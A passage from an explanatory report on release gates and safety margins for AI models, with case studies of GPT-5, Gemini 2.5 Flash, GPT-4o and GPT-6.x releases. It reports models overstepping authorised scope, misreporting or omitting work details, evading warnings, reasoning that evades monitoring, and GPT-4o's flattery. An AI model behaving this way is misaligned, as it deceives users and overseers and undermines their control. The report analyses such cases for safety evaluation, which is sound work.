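2. On the first part, estimate every criterion for every configuration, and keep only the undominated ones.
3. Still on the first part, calculate how likely each is to meet the limits, and put the likeliest first.
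4. On the second part, test them in that order at level δ and stop at the first failure.
5. Among those that passed, choose the best on the criteria that have no limit, such as cost. If none passed, release nothing.

A configuration can make the list through luck in the first part of the data, but it then has to pass on data that wasn't used to select it. If its true rate is 50 and the first estimate was 37, the second estimate will probably be closer to 50. Leaving out dominated configurations also keeps the list short, so the developer has fewer tests to get through before reaching a cheap configuration that meets the limits.

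The researchers tried this on BERT, a small language model from 2018, which they made faster by skipping some of its layers, attention heads (parts that relate words to each other) and input words. Combining the settings gave 6,480 configurations. They aimed to minimise computation with at most a 10% chance that the loss of accuracy would exceed a set limit.

On one of five text-classification tasks, the researchers repeated the selection with 100 different splits of the data. Choosing the configuration that used the least computation among those that appeared to meet the limit broke the limit more than 10% of the time, and so did requiring a small p-value from each configuration without correcting for the number tested. All the corrected methods broke it at most 10% of the time, and among them Pareto Testing found the configurations that used the least computation on all five tasks. On another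 task, it also limited the loss of accuracy for the worst-served class of texts. A search program that examined only 50 configurations gave reasonable results, though trying the whole grid was sometimes better.

The researchers' method would need some changes to work for disallowed content. Their loss counts examples that the full model gets right and the faster one gets wrong, but ignores the reverse, which they describe as rare. With policy violations, the reverse is common. If two equally safe configurations each violate the policy in 50 of the same 100,000 conversations, and 25 of those conversations are the same for both, the loss would show an increase of 25 per 100,000, twice the margin in the table. The developer should use a p-value from a method that counts changes in both directions, such as Tango's.

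Splitting the sample also uses a lot of data when each test needs about 500,000 responses. A developer could choose and order its configurations using a small challenge set, and save the representative traffic for the final tests. A misleading challenge set would waste some tests, but it wouldn't raise the chance of approving a bad configuration.

The guarantee covers only the limits. When the developer chooses the configuration with the highest quality score among those that passed, that score is an inflated estimate of its quality. If the developer justifies the release by claiming that the configuration is superior to the incumbent, that claim needs a new sample or a separate correction.

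### GPT-6.1 Sol against Astra and GPT-6 Sol

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* presents the model as nearly as capable as GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the standard token price. Digital Trends reported OpenAI's safety figures below. The cost-per-task row covers Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific work, with the models at maximum effort.

| Measure | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
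| Input and output price per million tokens | probably $2 and $10 | $2 and $10 | $10 and $50 |
| Cached-input price | $0.20 | $0.10 | $1.00 |
| Cost per science task | | $5.47 | $23.80 |
| Failures in a computer-use safety stress test | 17.4% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Attempts to get round a warning | 64.4% | 23.5% | 17.4% |

Neither GPT-6.1 Sol nor Astra dominates the other. GPT-6.1 Sol is much cheaper, but it failed the stress test about 80% more often. On quality, the two match on the coding test DeepSWE, and Astra is 2.1 points ahead on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use.

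A developer might call GPT-6.1 Sol non-inferior to Astra on computer use if the developer had set a wide margin beforehand. The observed gap is 1.9 percentage points, so Sol would fail the test with a one-point margin at any sample size. If the test was small, the gap could still be due to chance. With independent samples, the gap would be significant at the 0.05 level only with about 690 or more cases per model.

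The failure rates in the table all measure what a model does while it operates a computer, not how often it produces disallowed content. A model could write no disallowed content and still delete somebody's files, so an assistant that operates computers needs separate tests for what it writes and what it does, each with its own margin.

The comparison with GPT-6 Sol depends on that model's price. OpenAI says the new cached-input price is 50% lower than GPT-6 Sol's, which implies that GPT-6 Sol's was $0.20. GPT-6 Sol's standard price in the table is inferred. Help Net Security reported in a headline that prices for GPT-6 Sol and Luna were 50% lower, and OpenAI lists GPT-5.6 Sol at $4 for input and $20 for output. If the cut started from those prices, GPT-6 Sol's standard prices were $2 and $10, the same as its successor's. Artificial Analysis found GPT-6.1 Sol 31% cheaper per task, so the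 overall cost probably fell.

GPT-6.1 Sol therefore appears better than GPT-6 Sol on quality, on the reported safety measures and probably on cost, but these results come from more than one configuration. Business Today's *OpenAI launches GPT 6.1 Sol with near Astra performance* reports that factual errors on hard prompts fell from 11.4% to 7.7% at low reasoning effort, while the score on the test AutomationBench rose 4.8 points at medium effort. The science score more than doubled at maximum effort. A developer would need results for every criterion at the same effort, including disallowed-content rates and latency, before concluding that one configuration dominates the other. OpenAI also updated GPT-6 Sol on 7 October, so the September figures describe an earlier version.

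### Astra's claimed Pareto improvement

OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra is a "Pareto improvement" over GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, meaning that it dominates both models on how often it handles harmful requests safely and how helpful it is on legitimate ones.

Reducing both violations and needless refusals is better evidence of improvement than reducing only one, because greater caution alone would reduce violations but increase needless refusals. Astra also did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of OpenAI's tests for users under 18, and on ambiguous conversations about self-harm and violence.

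The evidence is limited, though, because the hard prompts come from older models' failures, which can favour a new model, and the tests leave out the filters. Despite the overall improvement, Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on hate in prompts that combine text and images. OpenAI says this regression is not statistically significant and that Astra was on par or better across all its safety evaluations, but a non-significant regression doesn't establish non-inferiority on hate.

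The claim also covers only two criteria. OpenAI reports in its safety overview that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes while reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there, although OpenAI bases these findings largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. A developer that counts ease of monitoring as a safety criterion couldn't say that Astra dominates GPT-5.6 Sol on safety. Astra also costs two and a half times as much per token, so a developer that counts price couldn't say that it dominates overall.

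## What developers did when a safety score fell

When a candidate model is better overall but worse on one safety measure, a developer with a limit on safety has to drop the release, fix the fault or make an exception. The table lists four such decisions.

| Model | What got worse | Disallowed content? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-main, August 2025 | Threatening hate and exploitative sexual content | Yes | Released |
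| Gemini 2.5 Flash, April to June 2025 | Policy violations on text and image prompts | Yes | Released |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Flattery, which no release test measured | No | Released, then rolled back |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Staying within authorised scope and reporting its work accurately | No | Withheld |

Developers treat disallowed content separately from obeying restrictions and avoiding deception. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI covers disallowed content in a chapter on model safety and the other two in a chapter on alignment.

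### Two significant drops in gpt-5-main

gpt-5-main was the fast model in GPT-5 and the successor to GPT-4o, so OpenAI compared those two on its hard prompts. The new model did significantly better on requests for help with violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, which OpenAI credited to its safe-completion training. It did significantly worse in two categories, hate/threatening and sexual/exploitative.

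OpenAI released the model. In response to the drop on threatening hate, it pointed out that o4-mini, a small reasoning model already in service, performed about as badly, with a not_unsafe score of 0.724 (a disallowed-content rate of 27.6% on these prompts). In response to the drop on exploitative sexual content, OpenAI's researchers read the outputs and judged that they broke the policy but were of low severity. The company promised improvements in all categories, especially these two, but set no date.

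The comparison with o4-mini shows that OpenAI already tolerated such a rate in a live product, but not that gpt-5-main protected its users as well as their previous model, GPT-4o. OpenAI's table of successors pairs o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini. A developer that accepts any live model as the comparator also loosens its limit over time. If three live models fail on 10%, 15% and 28% of the prompts in a category, and each replacement only has to match the worst of them, all three replacements can fail on 28%.

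The release had large benefits. gpt-5-main gave 44% fewer responses with a major factual error than GPT-4o did. Many weighted sums of benefits and safety scores would favour releasing it, but a tight margin in every category would have blocked it. Three months earlier, OpenAI had said that its safety evaluations could block a release. If these prompts were among those evaluations, the standard must have been looser than "no significant drop in any category".

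### Gemini 2.5 Flash

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) compares both the preview and the general release with the previous model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, on automated tests. The table gives the changes in percentage points. An increase is worse for violations and better for instruction following.

| Test | Preview | General release |
|---|---|---|
| Violations on text prompts | +4.1 | +8.7 |
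| Violations on prompts with images | +9.6 | +12.9 |
| Violations across several languages | −0.49 | +1.55 |
| Following instructions while remaining safe | +30.1 | +33.5 |

The card gives only changes, so readers can't tell how large the increases are relative to the old rates. A rise of 8.7 points would nearly triple Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate of policy violations on text prompts if the old rate was 5%, but would increase it by 29% if the old rate was 30%.

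The increase on text prompts more than doubled between the preview and the general release, but part of that may come from a change in the tests. Google says it has improved its evaluations since its previous model cards. *Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Raises Safety Concerns in AI Testing*, an article on AiNews.com, gives the same preview figures from an earlier Google report. If Google reused those figures and ran the new evaluations only on the general release, the two sets of results are not comparable.

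Google attributed the lower score to training Gemini 2.5 to follow instructions more closely, and to newer models being more willing to answer prompts that older ones may have refused wrongly. Its staff also reviewed the flagged content and found that the losses were overwhelmingly either false positives or "not egregious". The real violations were concentrated in explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful material, mostly in creative work such as historical fiction.

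False positives inflate the measured increase only if the grader produces more of them on the new model. That is plausible here, because a model that complies with a request to write a bigoted character in a historical novel produces more text that resembles hate speech. But Google doesn't say how many of the flags were mistakes, so the true increase could be close to zero or close to the published figure.

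Google based the release decision on other tests. It also runs what it calls assurance evaluations, in which people outside the development team use prompts the team hasn't seen. In these evaluations, the model performed similarly to Gemini 2.0 Flash on content policies, including child safety. Google's internal Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the data and made the release decisions.

Hiding the assurance prompts from developers is a good safeguard against tuning a model to the test. But such tuning would usually make the development results look better than the assurance results, and here they looked worse. Either the development tests exaggerated the deterioration or the assurance tests were so easy that they missed it. Google published no figure or margin for "similar", so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

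Later models in the Flash series had lower violation rates on text prompts. Each figure below compares a model with its predecessor.

- Gemini 3 Flash lowered the rate by 3.1 points, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*.
- Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* reports a further fall of 3.9 points.
- Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* reports another 1.35.

Adding these changes to the rise of 8.7 points puts the rate for Gemini 3.6 Flash about 0.35 points above that of Gemini 2.0 Flash. This sum is rough because Google changes its tests between model cards. If it is nearly right, the series took three more releases to return to about its old level. Gemini 3 Flash would have passed a test against its predecessor even though its rate was still 5.6 points above that of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Only a comparison with a fixed reference would have revealed that gap.

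### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

No safety score fell before OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o, because it had no release test for flattery. OpenAI says its offline evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported flattery. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of these doubts but launched it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

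According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. A limit on disallowed content would not have protected them from the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update. The update could have passed a strict non-inferiority test in every category, since flattering a user or endorsing an impulsive decision usually doesn't violate content policy.

The cause was also a failure of weighting. During training, OpenAI scored the model's responses with several reward signals, each with its own weight. It believes that the new signals together weakened the influence of the main one, which had been limiting flattery. Adding signals could have this effect without anyone deciding that flattery was acceptable.

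OpenAI announced several changes to its launch rules:

- It would formally treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It had previously used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress.
- It would block a launch on the strength of indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even if trials with users looked good.
- It would add tests for flattery to its deployment process and improve its offline evaluations and user trials more generally.
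- In some cases, users could opt in to an early "alpha" test and comment before the launch.
- It would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

These rules commit OpenAI to blocking launches over behaviour, but OpenAI also describes the decision as "weighing both quantitative and qualitative signals". Letting any uneasy tester veto a launch would have stopped the April update, but it might also stop many good ones. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out well. Testers' impressions are most useful as a warning that something needs measuring, after which the developer can set a margin for it.

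By August, OpenAI had the measurements of flattery it had previously lacked. It scored responses on a fixed set of conversations, and gpt-5-main scored 0.052, down from GPT-4o's 0.145. In early user trials, flattery was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. A developer could use either measure as a guardrail metric for the next release.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its flagship model. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation, or on telling users what work it had done.

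The details come mostly from the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays the Journal's report that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, did not accurately disclose its actions in some tests, and tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model used external tools when doing so was unsafe.

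The model was less prone than earlier ones to what Jain called "laziness", meaning giving up when a task becomes difficult. An agent that lacks permission to open a file can stop and ask, or it can look for another way in. Training that rewards finishing the task may encourage the second response. Jain described a trade-off between laziness and this kind of workaround, in which the company has to find the right balance.

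The decision itself worked like a limit rather than the weighted sum this suggests, because OpenAI did not treat the model's persistence as making up for its overreach. A developer can weigh one behaviour against another when training a model and setting the limit, and still refuse to move the limit for a particular candidate.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task and might go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. If GPT-6 Astra is the baseline for a new model, a relative margin is useless because it allows no increase from zero. With an absolute margin of one percentage point, and no failures by either model, the new model would need about 380 independent cases to pass a non-inferiority test.

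OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol even though it tried to get round warnings more often than GPT-6 Astra in the published computer-use tests. It did so much less often than GPT-6 Sol, the model it replaced. The release is consistent with a limit set relative to each model's own predecessor, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed that it used such a rule.

The decision is good evidence that a release gate can hold under commercial pressure, because OpenAI announced it a day before its developer conference. But days earlier OpenAI had disclosed that its models had accessed US government websites, which would have made a risky launch unusually embarrassing. The same gate might be less likely to hold without a recent incident like that.

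Limiting a model's public release also does not protect the people and systems it can affect during testing. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* notes that the recent incidents with rogue agents came largely from internal evaluations, not from customers' use. Jain said the company wants its models to be safe in both settings but has an "extremely high bar" for those it ships to users. OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally.

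Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes the system card's finding that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra despite this decline, although poor reporting was one of the two reasons it had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra.

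OpenAI may have had a good reason. The deterioration may have been smaller, and leaving out an obstacle may be less serious than misreporting an action. The company also expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour. If it had published a margin for inaccurate reporting, outsiders could tell whether the later model met the standard the earlier one had missed or whether the standard had changed.

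### Low severity and low rates as reasons for a waiver

A waiver is a decision to release a candidate even though a guardrail metric got worse. The best argument for granting one on the basis of low severity is that a violation rate counts mild and severe violations equally. Suppose the incumbent has 100 violations on a test, 20 of them severe, and the candidate has 130, 5 of them severe. If a severe violation does ten times as much harm as a mild one, total harm falls from 280 units to 175, although the violation rate rises by 30%. OpenAI has some evidence of such a shift. It reports that safe-completion training made the remaining failures less severe, but its example compares gpt-5-thinking with o3, not gpt-5-main with GPT-4o.

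Severity reviews can be biased because they usually begin only after a candidate has failed, when reviewers know that a lenient verdict will allow the launch. OpenAI and Google both describe a review of the new model's outputs, but neither mentions a matching review of the old model's. Without one, nobody knows whether violations became more or less severe. Small reviews can also miss severe cases. If reviewers read 50 violations chosen at random and find none that are severe, up to about 6% of all violations could still be severe. A fair review would mix outputs from both models, hide which model wrote each, and use a severity scale fixed beforehand. Better still, the developer can set separate margins for mild and severe violations before the test, which removes the need for a waiver.

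OpenAI accepted the increase in sexual content with GPT-5.6 Sol because the absolute rate was low. A large percentage rise from a tiny base adds few violations, and a developer that blocks every such rise will give up real benefits for very little safety. But "low" has no meaning without a number, and a developer can use the same reasoning to accept a similar rise in the next release. Setting a maximum rate in advance solves both problems. The argument also requires a rate estimated from representative traffic, so it could not have justified the drops in gpt-5-main's safety scores, which OpenAI measured on hard prompts with far higher failure rates.

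### Noise and other safeguards

OpenAI attributed three further drops in gpt-5-main's scores to natural noise because they were not statistically significant. Blocking a release over every drop would be a mistake, since equally safe models often score differently by chance.

Noise is a weak explanation when the drops form a pattern. The three categories with non-significant drops were non-violent hate, harassment/threatening and sexual/minors. The first two are close in subject to hate/threatening and the third to sexual/exploitative, both of which had significant drops. Chance could produce this pattern, but so could a general weakening on hateful and sexual requests. The jailbreak results are similarly uncertain. gpt-5-main gave unsafe answers to 5.2% of the prompts about violence, compared with 4.5% for GPT-4o, and OpenAI called this close to parity. If each model were tested on a separate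 sample of independent prompts, a gap of that size would become significant only at about 7,200 prompts per model.

Noise is also the easiest explanation to check, because the developer can run new prompts before the release. It should do this at least for sexual content involving minors, where an unexplained drop in the safety score is hardest to excuse.

Other safeguards can justify a waiver because users receive the output of the whole system. If the model's rate rises from 50 to 75 per 100,000 and a filter stops 80% of violations, the rate that reaches users rises only from 10 to 15. The relative increase is still 50%, so this reason is a version of the argument that the absolute rate is low. It is stronger if the developer improves the filter at the same time. In this example, the filter would have to stop about 87% of violations to keep the rate that reaches users at 10 per 100,000.

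The developer also has to test the filter on the new model's violations, which it may catch less often than the old model's. A filter in ChatGPT may not protect people who use the same model through another company's product. If a developer uses the same filter to excuse lower safety scores in one release after another, the model can become much less safe without the filter.

### Unpublished margins and unnamed decision-makers

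The developers published no margin for any of these four decisions. Outsiders can see that gpt-5-main and Gemini 2.5 Flash got worse on some measures, but they can't tell whether the companies made exceptions to internal limits or had limits loose enough for both models to pass. OpenAI has announced that GPT-6.1 Astra missed a bar, but it hasn't published the bar or the model's scores.

The people who signed off are mostly unknown too. Google DeepMind names the council that made its release decisions but not the members who approved this one. OpenAI writes of the GPT-4o launch only that "we decided". Jain explained the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, but the news reports don't establish who made it. Publishing names could expose staff to harassment, so a developer might reasonably publish the role instead, such as the head of safety systems. It could also publish the reason for the waiver, the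 evidence, any dissent, and a deadline for fixing the fault. A deadline would let outsiders check a promise such as the one OpenAI made about gpt-5-main.

Public cases may also make developers look more lenient than they are. A released model usually gets a system card, which can reveal a lower score, but a candidate's failure on an internal test may never become public. A newspaper revealed OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, and companies may have rejected other candidates because of their disallowed-content rates without disclosing it.
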